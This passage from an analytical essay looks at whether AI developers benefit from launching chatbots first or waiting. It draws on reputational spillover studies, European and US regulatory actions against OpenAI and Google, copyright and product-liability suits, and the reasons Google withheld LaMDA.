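Barnett and King tested this idea on the chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. They excluded the disaster from their data and examined whether it had changed how investors reacted to much smaller accidents. Using data on 735 companies, they measured how an accident at one firm affected the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry. The average accident cut these other firms' share value by about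 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% afterwards. From 1990, once the industry had introduced a safety and public information programme called Responsible Care, the loss was negligible.

Over the whole period, an average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4%. By this rough comparison, bystanders lost about a fifth as much as the company at fault in accidents before Bhopal, and almost four-fifths as much in those afterwards. Both levels of spillover are far above the 4% that made waiting unprofitable for identical firms in the previous section's worked example. The incumbent with more to lose had a limit of nearly a fifth, so waiting would have been a close call for it at the pre-Bhopal level and a mistake at the later one.

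The comparison probably makes waiting look worse than it is, though. In the worked example, the two products share every fault, so a company could be hurt by a rival's failure only if it waited. If its own product were safe, a rival's failure could damage its reputation whether or not it had launched, so that damage would not be a reason to launch sooner.

Some rivals do even worse than these averages. Barnett and King cite earlier research by Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Such results are hard to apply to a company with no product on sale. GM's customers could stop buying its cars at once, whereas a company with an unreleased chatbot has no chatbot sales to lose. Any damage would come later, if the public had lost interest in chatbots or officials had become suspicious of them.

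### Whether a follower gets less blame for the same mistake

Barnett and King give a reason why a follower might get less blame than the launcher, even though its product is just as easy to screenshot once released. People change their opinions after an accident only if they learn something new from it, and they learn little from a familiar kind of accident. Barnett and King quote Slovic and Weber's observation that a train crash may cause little public disturbance even if it kills many people, while a small incident in a poorly understood technology can have immense consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. By this reasoning, the first chatbot to invent a court ruling makes headlines and the tenth does not, because by then the public knows that chatbots do this.

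Reports of AI failures are no longer rare. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, added 148 entries in May, June and July 2026. An ordinary mistake now probably attracts less attention than a similar one did in 2022, whichever company makes it. This favours companies that launch late, but those that launched early also benefit as time passes, so two companies that make the same mistake in 2026 might get equally little blame.

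An earlier failure can also make people react more strongly to later ones. After the Bhopal disaster, small accidents affected the share prices of other chemical companies more than they had before. If a launcher's product caused something terrible, a follower might have to release its own product when even minor errors drew heavy news coverage. Followers therefore probably benefit most when the launcher's failures are embarrassing but not frightening.

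A follower also finds it harder to claim that it didn't know the risk. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story, readers thought the developer that had ignored its own test results was better able to foresee the harm than the user who ordered it. A rival's widely reported failure is a similar warning. But readers blamed a developer that skipped its tests about as much as one that ignored the results, so it is not clear that having been warned would add much blame. Neither result comes from comparing a company that launched first with a follower.

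### What share prices reveal about AI failures

There are few studies of real AI incidents, and most concern companies that use AI rather than develop it. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) examines five American financial companies. After an AI incident, their shares lost an average of 21.04% relative to expectations, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. The spillover was less than 1% of the company's own loss, far below anything in the chemical data. With only five companies, one or two very bad cases could account for most of the average. Investors also judge a bank mainly on its lending, so one bank's faulty software gives them little reason to think worse of another. They might react differently if both companies' main product were a chatbot.

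The size of the loss may also vary with the circumstances. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2025) examines how failures of AI services affect a company's value, taking account of the type of failure, the industry, company size and the year.

Share prices are a poor guide to blame when those of AI companies rise and fall together. Researchers usually conduct an event study, in which they predict a share's return from the movements of the market and the industry, then attribute any difference from the actual return to the news. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by Brattle, an economic consultancy that works on lawsuits, warns that the result can be distorted when the news also moves rivals' shares. Suppose a launcher's failure lowers its own shares by 5% and its rivals' by 2%. Researchers who use those rivals to measure the industry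 may attribute only three percentage points of the launcher's fall to the failure and the other two to an industry-wide decline. The method also cannot measure losses at a private company, as OpenAI was when it released ChatGPT.

There is therefore little direct evidence on AI developers. None of these studies compares the blame that the first company to launch and a follower receive for the same fault. Surveying the same people about several AI companies before and after one company's product failed would be more informative than another experiment with an invented chatbot. It could show whether trust moved from that company to its rivals or fell for all of them. Repeating the survey after a follower's product failed would test whether launching second helped.

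### Ways to reduce blame without waiting

A company that fears blame can release its product with a warning or limit who can use it and for what. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and Google called Bard an experiment. With these labels, the companies warned users to expect mistakes, which should make each mistake less surprising and shift some responsibility to people who rely on the product anyway.

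The best evidence that advance warning works is indirect and comes from Responsible Care, a programme that required chemical companies to tell their neighbours about the risks of their plants. Members gave thousands of plant tours. Earlier studies had found that members did not cut pollution any faster than other companies. Yet after the programme began, an accident at a member company did less harm to the rest of the industry, which suggests that openness helped even where performance did not improve. Members gained no extra protection from accidents elsewhere. If the same holds for AI, a company that launches first and explains how chatbots fail partly protects its rivals, and a rival's own warnings will do little to protect it from the first company's mistakes.

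A two-word label is much weaker than a programme of tours and public meetings. It may also backfire, since a company that warned of a fault can hardly claim not to have foreseen it. Meta called Galactica a demonstration and still had to close it within days. A label probably works best for minor errors that users can easily spot, and worst for errors that hurt someone who never saw the warning.

What a company says after a failure also seems to matter. Borah and Tellis found that advertisements apologising for a recall harmed both the recalled brand and its rivals, perhaps because they reminded people of the problem. The AMA digest advises companies that resemble a recalled brand to avoid comparisons with it. But when Longoni and colleagues told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the expected chance of another failure fell from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for people.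 Telling participants that a person oversaw the algorithm's decisions also removed the effect. A follower may therefore do better to describe its own safeguards than to advertise against the launcher's mistakes.

Waiting lists and topic restrictions instead reduce the number of failures that occur in public. Suppose again that a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. If a company admits 10,000 people and each has ten conversations, the chance that at least one of them meets the fault is about 63%. If the company also blocks the topics that produce nine-tenths of such faults, the chance falls to about 10%. With a million such users and the same restrictions, the company should expect the fault to appear about ten times. A waiting list gives the company time to find and fix faults, but it protects the company less as it admits more people, and journalists can join it too. Blocking topics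 reduces faults by the same proportion however many users there are, provided that the company knows which topics to block.

These limits are also easier to set at launch than to impose later, because a company that starts with narrow access and widens it gradually takes nothing away from its customers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer that discovers dangerous behaviour after release could limit how much each customer can use the model, filter its output, prohibit certain uses or shut it down. The proposals concern catastrophic risks, but the same tools could contain an embarrassing fault. They work only while the developer controls access to the model, and the paper warns that using them can itself damage a company's reputation and finances, partly because customers come to depend on what the model can do.

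## Which legal costs depend on launching first

In the model by Choi and colleagues, the cost of a failure, *L*, is legal liability. A company may face some of that liability because its product was the first that everyone noticed, and it can avoid that part by waiting. The rest comes from how the company built its AI model or from what the product did to someone, and waiting does not remove it. A claim is of this second kind if the company would still have faced it had it released the same product a year after a rival.

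Regulators are the most likely source of legal costs that depend on launching first. They have limited staff and can choose their targets, so they will probably start with the product in the news. Courts, by contrast, have to deal with whichever company an injured person sues.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' card numbers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry after reading press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

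Most of the Italian authority's order had little to do with the bug. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four main findings under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

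A rival's chatbot would have had the same problems if it had been trained on web text and released with as little preparation. OpenAI faced the order partly because ChatGPT was famous. Liguori and Foco mention both "vast media coverage" and the data leak as background to the order. But fame was not essential, since the Garante had issued a similar order in February 2023 against Replika, a much less prominent companion chatbot.

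The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April to get the ban suspended. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data and show it to people before they signed up. It had to let both users and non-users object to the use of their data in training. It had to rely on users' consent or its own "legitimate interest", instead of its contract with them, as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to give people a way to get false statements about them corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to ask Italian users their age. The other two conditions, which had later deadlines, were a plan for verifying ages and an information campaign in the Italian media.

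ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April (Fortune, 2023), after about four weeks offline. In March it had 1.8 million monthly users there. OpenAI had not solved the problem of false statements. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct them, and offered people a form and an email address for their requests.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €9 million was for failures of transparency, legal basis and age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the leak to the Garante. The other €5.68 million was for the information campaign, which OpenAI had begun with a newspaper interview and advertisements without agreeing their content with the Garante. So more than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's response to the order rather than for its launch.

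OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had not planned to run a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it starts processing personal data, not once a product succeeds. It also treated the competitive advantage OpenAI gained from the violations as a reason for a heavier penalty. If regulators did this consistently, fines would offset some of the advantage companies gain by launching first without legal preparation. However, the fine was only about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, and a court later overturned it.

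The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it is based. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have passed its case to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

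ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the Irish authority will take up the alleged violations, but *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that Ireland may be unable to punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland can't, perhaps no European regulator can. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported in March that the Garante could still appeal and that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

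A company's early conduct can still lead to legal trouble years later. PPC Land (2026) reported that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had, from the start, collected personal data without valid consent. In Italy, though, the consequences for OpenAI so far have been four weeks offline, legal fees, a guarantee for the amount of the fine while the case continued, and changes that European law would have required anyway.

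OpenAI could also have reduced its legal risk without waiting for a rival to launch. An Irish subsidiary, recognised before the launch, would have given it one main regulator instead of about thirty. Italy might still have imposed its ban, since national authorities keep emergency powers even when another country's regulator leads, but a separate Italian fine would have been much less likely. Google already had its European headquarters in Dublin, so it would largely have avoided this cost even if it had launched first.

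### What followers did with Italy's conditions

Google had Italy's list of conditions two months before it tried to bring Bard to the European Union. By May 2023, Bard was available in more than 180 countries but in no EU member state, 9to5Google reported. In June, Google told the Irish authority that it planned to launch in the EU that week. According to Silicon Republic, Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner there, said the authority had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires this written analysis of a product's privacy risks for high-risk uses of personal data. Google postponed the launch.

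OpenAI had also been late with its assessment, the first draft of which was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release. Google may have written an assessment without yet sharing it, but it had not done enough to satisfy its regulator. It came close to repeating OpenAI's mistake even though it had the chance to learn from it.

Google began rolling out Bard in Europe on 13 July. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) quotes the Irish authority as saying that, before the rollout, Google had made its use of data more transparent and given users more control. Users could opt out of some uses of their data, an option similar to one Italy had required OpenAI to offer. Google made these changes without a public ban or a fine, which is the kind of advantage the argument for waiting predicts.

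Google gave up more time in the EU market than OpenAI did. EU users got Bard 16 weeks after users in the US and UK. Italians had used ChatGPT for four months before losing it for four weeks, and most of the EU never lost it. A company that wants to avoid a public order from a regulator has to do its legal work before release, which delays the launch in every country the work covers.

Regulators also questioned Google, though less publicly. On 15 June 2023, nearly three months after Bard opened in Britain, the country's data protection regulator asked for Bard's impact assessments (ICO, 2023). The Irish authority later opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, a model behind Bard, to determine whether Google had protected people's privacy as the GDPR requires, according to GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models*.

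Other late arrivals did worse. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. That August the authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Garante banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Cross-Border Data Forum described that ban as still in force in March 2026 and attributed it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. OpenAI, which had launched two years earlier and cooperated, resumed service in a month.

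Followers benefited from clearer rules. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board published its first EU-wide guidance on training and releasing AI models. A company entering the market after that had a much better idea of what regulators wanted than OpenAI did in 2022, though it could not expect them to be more lenient.

### The American inquiry of 2023

In July 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. The law firm Mintz (2023) reports that the agency wanted to know whether OpenAI had been unfair or deceptive in how it handled data or in ways that put consumers at risk of harm, "including reputational harm". The phrase refers to the reputations of people a chatbot makes false statements about. The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023) notes that such cases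 are rare, and links the FTC's interest to language models' tendency to invent facts.

The FTC probably started with OpenAI because of its prominence. In March, and again three days before the news broke, an advocacy group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the agency to investigate the company, LexBlog (2023) reported. Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot also invented facts, and both were open to the public by July, but neither Google nor Microsoft is known to have received a similar demand. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a company that launched first and its followers. But ChatGPT had far more users than its rivals, so its popularity may have mattered more than its release date.

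The inquiry brought bad publicity as well as legal work. FTC investigations are normally confidential, but someone leaked this demand, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) to the agency's chair. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) called the investigation the strongest regulatory threat the company had yet faced. By the end of 2025 the FTC had announced no charges.

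The first company to be sued can also win rulings that help its rivals. In June 2023 a Georgia radio host, Mark Walters, sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had generated a false claim for a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that its answers could be wrong. Any chatbot company can cite the ruling without having paid for the defence, although it does not bind courts elsewhere.

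### Copyright: the follower paid first

Legal claims about how a company built its model may not depend on when it launches, because the conduct at issue can happen before any release. A developer that trains a language model on books must first copy them. If that copying is unlawful, delaying the release does not make it lawful.

Novelists and other writers sued OpenAI in the summer of 2023, and *The New York Times* sued it that December. The writers in *Bartz v. Anthropic* did not sue until August 2024, but in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle their case, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. OpenAI had reached no comparable settlement by then. Anthropic's payment was more than eighty times the fine Italy had imposed on OpenAI.

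Anthropic's liability in *Bartz* did not depend on when it released Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic had downloaded them in 2021 and 2022, before it released any product.

Later, Anthropic bought millions of printed books and scanned them, and Alsup found that lawful. So a developer can reduce this risk by changing how it gets its training data. Waiting to launch helps only if the company has not yet collected the data and uses the time to learn from other companies' lawsuits. It would not have helped a company with a finished chatbot, like Google in 2022, because the copying was already done.

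Releasing a model can still affect when a company is sued. Authors are unlikely to sue over a model they have never heard of, and they have more reason to sue if the product succeeds. But the order in which companies were sued did not determine which one paid first, or how much.

### Character.AI and the company that had held back

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI after leaving Google, which would not release the chatbot they had built there. Their service opened to the public in September 2022 and lets people talk to invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had spent months talking to those characters, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

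Google had never run the service but had several ties to it. The founders had developed the underlying technology as Google employees, and Google later supplied Character.AI with computing power. In August 2024, six months after Setzer's death, Google rehired both founders, hired some of their staff, and paid for a licence to the company's technology, in a deal that press reports valued at about $2.7 billion.

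Garcia mainly argued that Character.AI was a defective product, designed in a way that endangered children and sold without adequate warnings. She also argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because its technology had gone into the product, and that it had aided the harm by providing computing services when it knew of the dangers. She used Google's past caution to suggest that it had understood the risks. Google answered that it and Character.AI were separate companies and that it had no role in designing or managing the app.

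In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including both arguments against Google. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true, so she did not decide whether Google was responsible, and no court later did. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not disclose.

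The case weakens one argument for waiting, that a large company can let a start-up take the risk of launching and buy into the technology once the product has succeeded. Google's experience suggests that ties to the start-up can also bring a share of the liability. A legal settlement would have the same effect as the harmful spillover in the earlier worked example, and a large enough one would make waiting unprofitable. Garcia's two arguments against Google rested largely on ties that predated the 2024 deal, so avoiding the deal might have made Google a less obvious defendant without removing the claims.

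Garcia needed specific links between Google and Character.AI, so the case does not show that a company is liable for the products of an independent rival. Google's exposure also did not depend on whether Character.AI was first, because the claims concerned what one product had allegedly done to one boy. OpenAI faced similar claims over ChatGPT in August 2025, nearly three years after the product's release, when the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued it.

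### Whether scrutiny now follows size

Two later FTC inquiries did not single out the company that launched first. In one of them, in September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. The seven included OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Meta, but also the much smaller Character.AI. All seven offered a similar type of product with a similar possible harm to children.

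In January 2024 the agency had sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study how investments and partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies affected competition. Anthropic was included because Amazon and Google had agreed to invest billions of dollars in it. In a January 2025 report, the agency's staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider and give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. The 2024 and 2025 orders are only weak evidence that followers now face the same legal risk, because they were for studies of the industry, whereas the 2023 demand to OpenAI was part of an investigation into possible lawbreaking.

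Anthropic released its first chatbot more than three months after ChatGPT, but the 2024 study still included it. Two possible explanations don't depend on the order of release. The first is size, since only a leading developer attracts investments that large. The second, suggested by the September 2025 orders, is that the FTC looks for products that may cause a particular kind of harm, even when a small company makes them.

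In 2023 ChatGPT was both the first widely used chatbot and the most popular, so it was hard to tell whether regulators questioned it because it was first or because it was biggest. The same will be true of the next new kind of AI product, at least for a few months, and a follower may again avoid the first round of questions. A small company could benefit for as long as it stays small. Google would have had less to gain from waiting, because regulators would notice its chatbot whenever it launched.

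## Google's withheld chatbot: reputational risk and the rival explanations

Google therefore had little legal reason to let a rival go first. Yet it had a working chatbot by 2020 and did not open one to the public until March 2023. The third premise of the argument for waiting, that an incumbent loses more than a start-up from the same failure, would explain the delay. Google's executives have given much the same reason, along with others, while a former colleague and the US government have offered less flattering explanations.

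### The chatbot that stayed inside Google

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, began the project as a sideline. He called his chatbot Meena and spent years refining it in private with other Google researchers. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, some employees worried about such programs after seeing what users had done to Microsoft's Tay. Google described Meena in a research paper in 2020, and the team asked to release the chatbot, at least in a limited form. OpenAI had done this with an earlier language model, GPT-2, which it gave to researchers but not to the public.

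Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said this was because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted these in 2018, amid staff protests against its military work. The subject became more sensitive in late 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough.

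Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also joined the project. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Pichai presented it at Google's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The public could not use LaMDA.

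De Freitas and Shazeer also wanted LaMDA in Google Assistant, a voice-operated helper that more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. When the two researchers prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

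Google may have come close to a release the following spring. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea when his conclusions began causing controversy internally. Google had fired Lemoine by the time he said this, and his account is hard to check. At the conference, Google presented AI Test Kitchen, the app of narrow demonstrations that it opened to users in August.

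Lemoine went public in June with his claim that LaMDA was sentient. Google put him on leave and fired him in July for violating its security policies, Fortune (2022) reported. LaMDA had drawn news coverage even though Google kept it private. AI researchers who discussed the case on Twitter agreed that the program was not sentient, but some blamed Lemoine's mistake on inflated claims about the technology by companies such as Google, according to a June article in Fortune (2022). Fortune (2022) also reported that Lemoine said in July that the chatbot held discriminatory views about some races and religions. Outsiders could not test either of his claims.

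ChatGPT appeared that November. At Google's staff meeting in December, one of the questions employees rated highest was whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean's remark about "reputational risk" came from a longer answer in a CNBC report republished by Newsio. He also said the technology was not ready for a broad release because models make things up when they are unsure. He joked that one might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs. He said accuracy mattered most in search-like products, while bias, toxicity and safety were paramount in others. But he added that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products".

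The company then moved quickly. Someone in management declared a "code red", and Google set up a fast-track review for AI projects, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* quotes an internal memo telling the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over its other projects. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release.

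### Why the same error could cost Google more

Dean and Pichai told staff that a mistake would hurt Google more than it would hurt OpenAI because people have to be able to trust the answers they get from Google. Part of the difference is scale, since billions of people used Google's search engine while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. If a billion of Google's users had tried LaMDA, a rare fault would have surfaced about a thousand times as often as the same fault in ChatGPT.

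Google could have avoided most of that exposure by giving only a few people access, as it later did with Bard's waiting list. So scale explains why it did not offer LaMDA to every search user, but not why it refused a small trial.

Users' expectations are harder to limit. In December 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "a mistake" to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. A start-up can give this warning about its only well-known product and still attract curious users. Google could have given it about an experimental chatbot, but not about search, and some users would not have distinguished between the two. If the chatbot had given them made-up facts, they might have started to doubt Google's search results too.

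Google also had far more revenue at stake than OpenAI, which had no comparable business to damage. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. Kahn (2023) puts the search business at $160 billion. If distrust led people to take 1% of their searches elsewhere, and revenue fell in proportion, Google would lose $1.6 billion a year.

The true loss might be smaller, because most searches earn nothing directly. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that about 80% of queries show no advertisements. Google loses very little revenue when someone stops trusting it on history but still uses it to shop for shoes.

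In the earlier model, however, the decision depended on the size of the loss relative to the profit from the new product. Google had no clear way to make money from a chatbot in 2022, and a popular one might have reduced its advertising income, so even a modest risk to search could justify holding back. OpenAI had little to lose and could gain a whole business.

This shows that the third premise was plausible for Google, and that its executives believed it. We can judge whether they were right by what happened when a Google chatbot did fail in public. Bard's first error cost Alphabet about $100 billion in market value, though some investors may have been worried less about trust than about Google falling behind.

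### Four explanations

Reputation is one of four common explanations for the delay. Each predicts something different about what Google would do.

| Explanation | Why Google held back | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Bad answers would reduce trust in Google's other products | Google becomes readier to release once the public expects chatbots to make mistakes, even if its own has not improved |
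| Product quality | The chatbot was not accurate or safe enough | Google releases when the chatbot reaches a set standard, whatever rivals do |
| Search advertising | A good chatbot would replace searches that earn money | Google holds back even an accurate chatbot until a rival threatens the same revenue |
| Failure to see the value | Leaders did not think a chatbot would matter much | Google invests little and shows little interest until a rival's chatbot becomes popular |

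Nobody had an accurate chatbot in 2022. If Google had had one, its decision whether to release it would have distinguished the reputation explanation from the advertising one, because a company worried only about its reputation would have released it.

Google's decision not to release Meena even in a limited form helps somewhat in choosing between the explanations. Protecting advertising is a poor explanation, because a chatbot open only to researchers would have taken almost no searches away from Google. Concern about product quality is not much better, since researchers are used to studying unfinished systems. Reputational risk is more plausible, because researchers could have published Meena's worst answers, which would have been linked to Google. The official reason, safety and fairness, is compatible with this, since a biased answer can harm the reader as well as the company, although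 a small trial would have exposed few people to harm.

Google's speed after ChatGPT's release is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four explanations predict it. ChatGPT had begun to get the public used to chatbots' mistakes, which lowered the reputational risk. It also threatened search revenue whether or not Google released anything, so holding back no longer protected that revenue. And its popularity would have convinced any executive who had doubted that people wanted a chatbot. Only the product-quality explanation does not predict the speed, because ChatGPT's release did not improve LaMDA.

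#### Was the product good enough?

Google's chatbot did need more work. Pichai has said that LaMDA had not had enough training from human feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). OpenAI had relied on such training to make ChatGPT. CNBC reported that Google's staff noticed in January 2023 that the answers from a test version called Apprentice Bard were improving. A Google spokesman later said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day.

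It is hard to tell how far LaMDA was behind ChatGPT. In one example recorded by Google staff who compared the two, LaMDA solved a riddle that ChatGPT got wrong. The riddle asked how many people are in a room if three women are there, two of them have just given birth, and the fathers come in. LaMDA correctly answered seven, and ChatGPT answered five. But the staff chose which examples to record, and a program that is good at riddles can still be abusive.

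The stronger evidence against the view that quality alone explains why Google withheld its chatbot is that Google lowered its standards. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from May 2023, reports that Google made it easier to launch experimental AI tools to small groups. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Google had accepted lower scores on some tests for experimental products. Google said it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect, because people were so excited about chatbots.

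Elizabeth Reid, a vice-president of search, testified in November 2023 that Google had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft (Bloomberg Law, *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft*, 2023). Even if she was right, Google had lowered its required standard after a rival's launch. A company would have had reason to do so if it cared about how the public would react to mistakes, but not if it cared only about quality or only about harm to users.

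#### Was Google protecting its advertising?

Mustafa Suleyman argued bluntly for the advertising explanation. He had co-founded DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought, and he left Google in 2022. "It's not that they were cautious," he told The Washington Post in May 2023. He said Google was unwilling to undermine its existing revenue and began "waking up" only when it faced a real external threat. Suleyman knew the company well, but he was launching a rival chatbot that week.

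Suleyman later gave a more mixed account, when he was running AI at Microsoft, another Google competitor. In ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*, he recalls that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who expected the chatbot to always invent facts, never be safe and undermine the search business. The other half thought it was the future of search and were desperate to release it. If this account is right, worries about revenue were mixed with worries about safety and accuracy, sometimes in the same people.

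*Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that the US Department of Justice made a similar argument in its antitrust case against Google. The department said that Google had been well ahead in generative AI but had held the technology back for fear of losing its search monopoly. It cited the speed of Google's response to Microsoft as evidence. Raghavan gave a different reason under oath, saying Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to offer the technology to users because of concerns about factuality and toxicity.

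Each side's explanation for the delay helped its case. The department needed to show that Google's conduct had harmed consumers, and delayed innovation would count as harm, while Google needed an innocent reason for the delay. The court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements, according to a later decision by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). That finding does not depend on why Google withheld LaMDA.

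Raghavan's figures weaken the advertising explanation somewhat. If four in five searches show no advertisements, a chatbot that answered factual questions could replace many searches with little loss of revenue. But people who used a chatbot for facts might eventually use it to shop, which would threaten that revenue. Reid said Google had also been building generative AI into internal versions of search since early 2022, which suggests that it was looking for a way to make the two work together. However, these versions put no revenue at risk because they stayed inside the company.

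Wanting to protect its existing business probably added to Google's caution. Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives feared for both the company's reputation and its search advertising. But concern about advertising cannot easily explain why Google turned down a release in 2020 that was too small to affect its revenue.

#### Did Google overlook what it had?

The evidence that Google's leaders failed to see the value of a chatbot is mixed. They presented LaMDA at the company's main event, and Pichai tried to keep its creators. De Freitas and Shazeer had been telling colleagues for years that chatbots would transform search. But executives could have admired the technology and still underestimated how many people would want to talk to it. Suleyman said that those who opposed a release "just couldn't get their heads around it".

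In an April 2026 podcast reported by PPC Land, Pichai said Google had developed the transformer to solve practical problems in translation and speech recognition, and had then used it to make some of its biggest improvements in search quality. His account answers the charge that Google ignored its own invention, but a company with profitable uses for language models inside its products may still have been slow to see that the model could be a product.

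### What executives said afterwards

Google's leaders have mostly discussed the delay since ChatGPT's success, when they had reason to present it as prudence. Dean's answer in December 2022 is the closest to the events, but even he was replying to staff who suspected that the company had blundered. Pichai had no such reason in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, when he told students in an interview published by Stanford GSB (2022) that companies become "more conservative in decision making" as they grow. The remark supports the idea that size had made Google cautious, but it was not about LaMDA. He was talking about companies in general and encouraging them to accept failure.

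Pichai later cited both reputation and quality. In October 2025 he said Google had faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI and that its chatbot still had many problems, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. In April 2026 he told the podcast that the internal version of LaMDA had been "a lot more toxic" and that years of measuring search quality had given Google higher standards. Dean had given both reasons in 2022, so Pichai did not invent them in hindsight.

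He has been less consistent about how deliberate the delay was. In March 2023 he said of ChatGPT, "Obviously, you always wish you had done it." By April 2026 he was saying, in The Free Press Journal's summary, that Google had chosen not to release its technology first. In another 2026 interview, reported by PPC Land, he said Google had had all the underlying technology but had not been organised to move fast enough. Google could have been both cautious and slow, but only caution would make the delay a strategy. By 2026 Google had largely caught up, which made it easier to describe the delay as patience.

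Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, was more critical of the company. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a Stanford eCorner talk from December 2025, he said Google had "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously enough after publishing it and not investing enough in the computing power to develop it. He said it had also been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". That fear is a concern about reputation. The first two failings reflect a failure to see the technology's value, which may also help to explain why LaMDA was not good enough to release.

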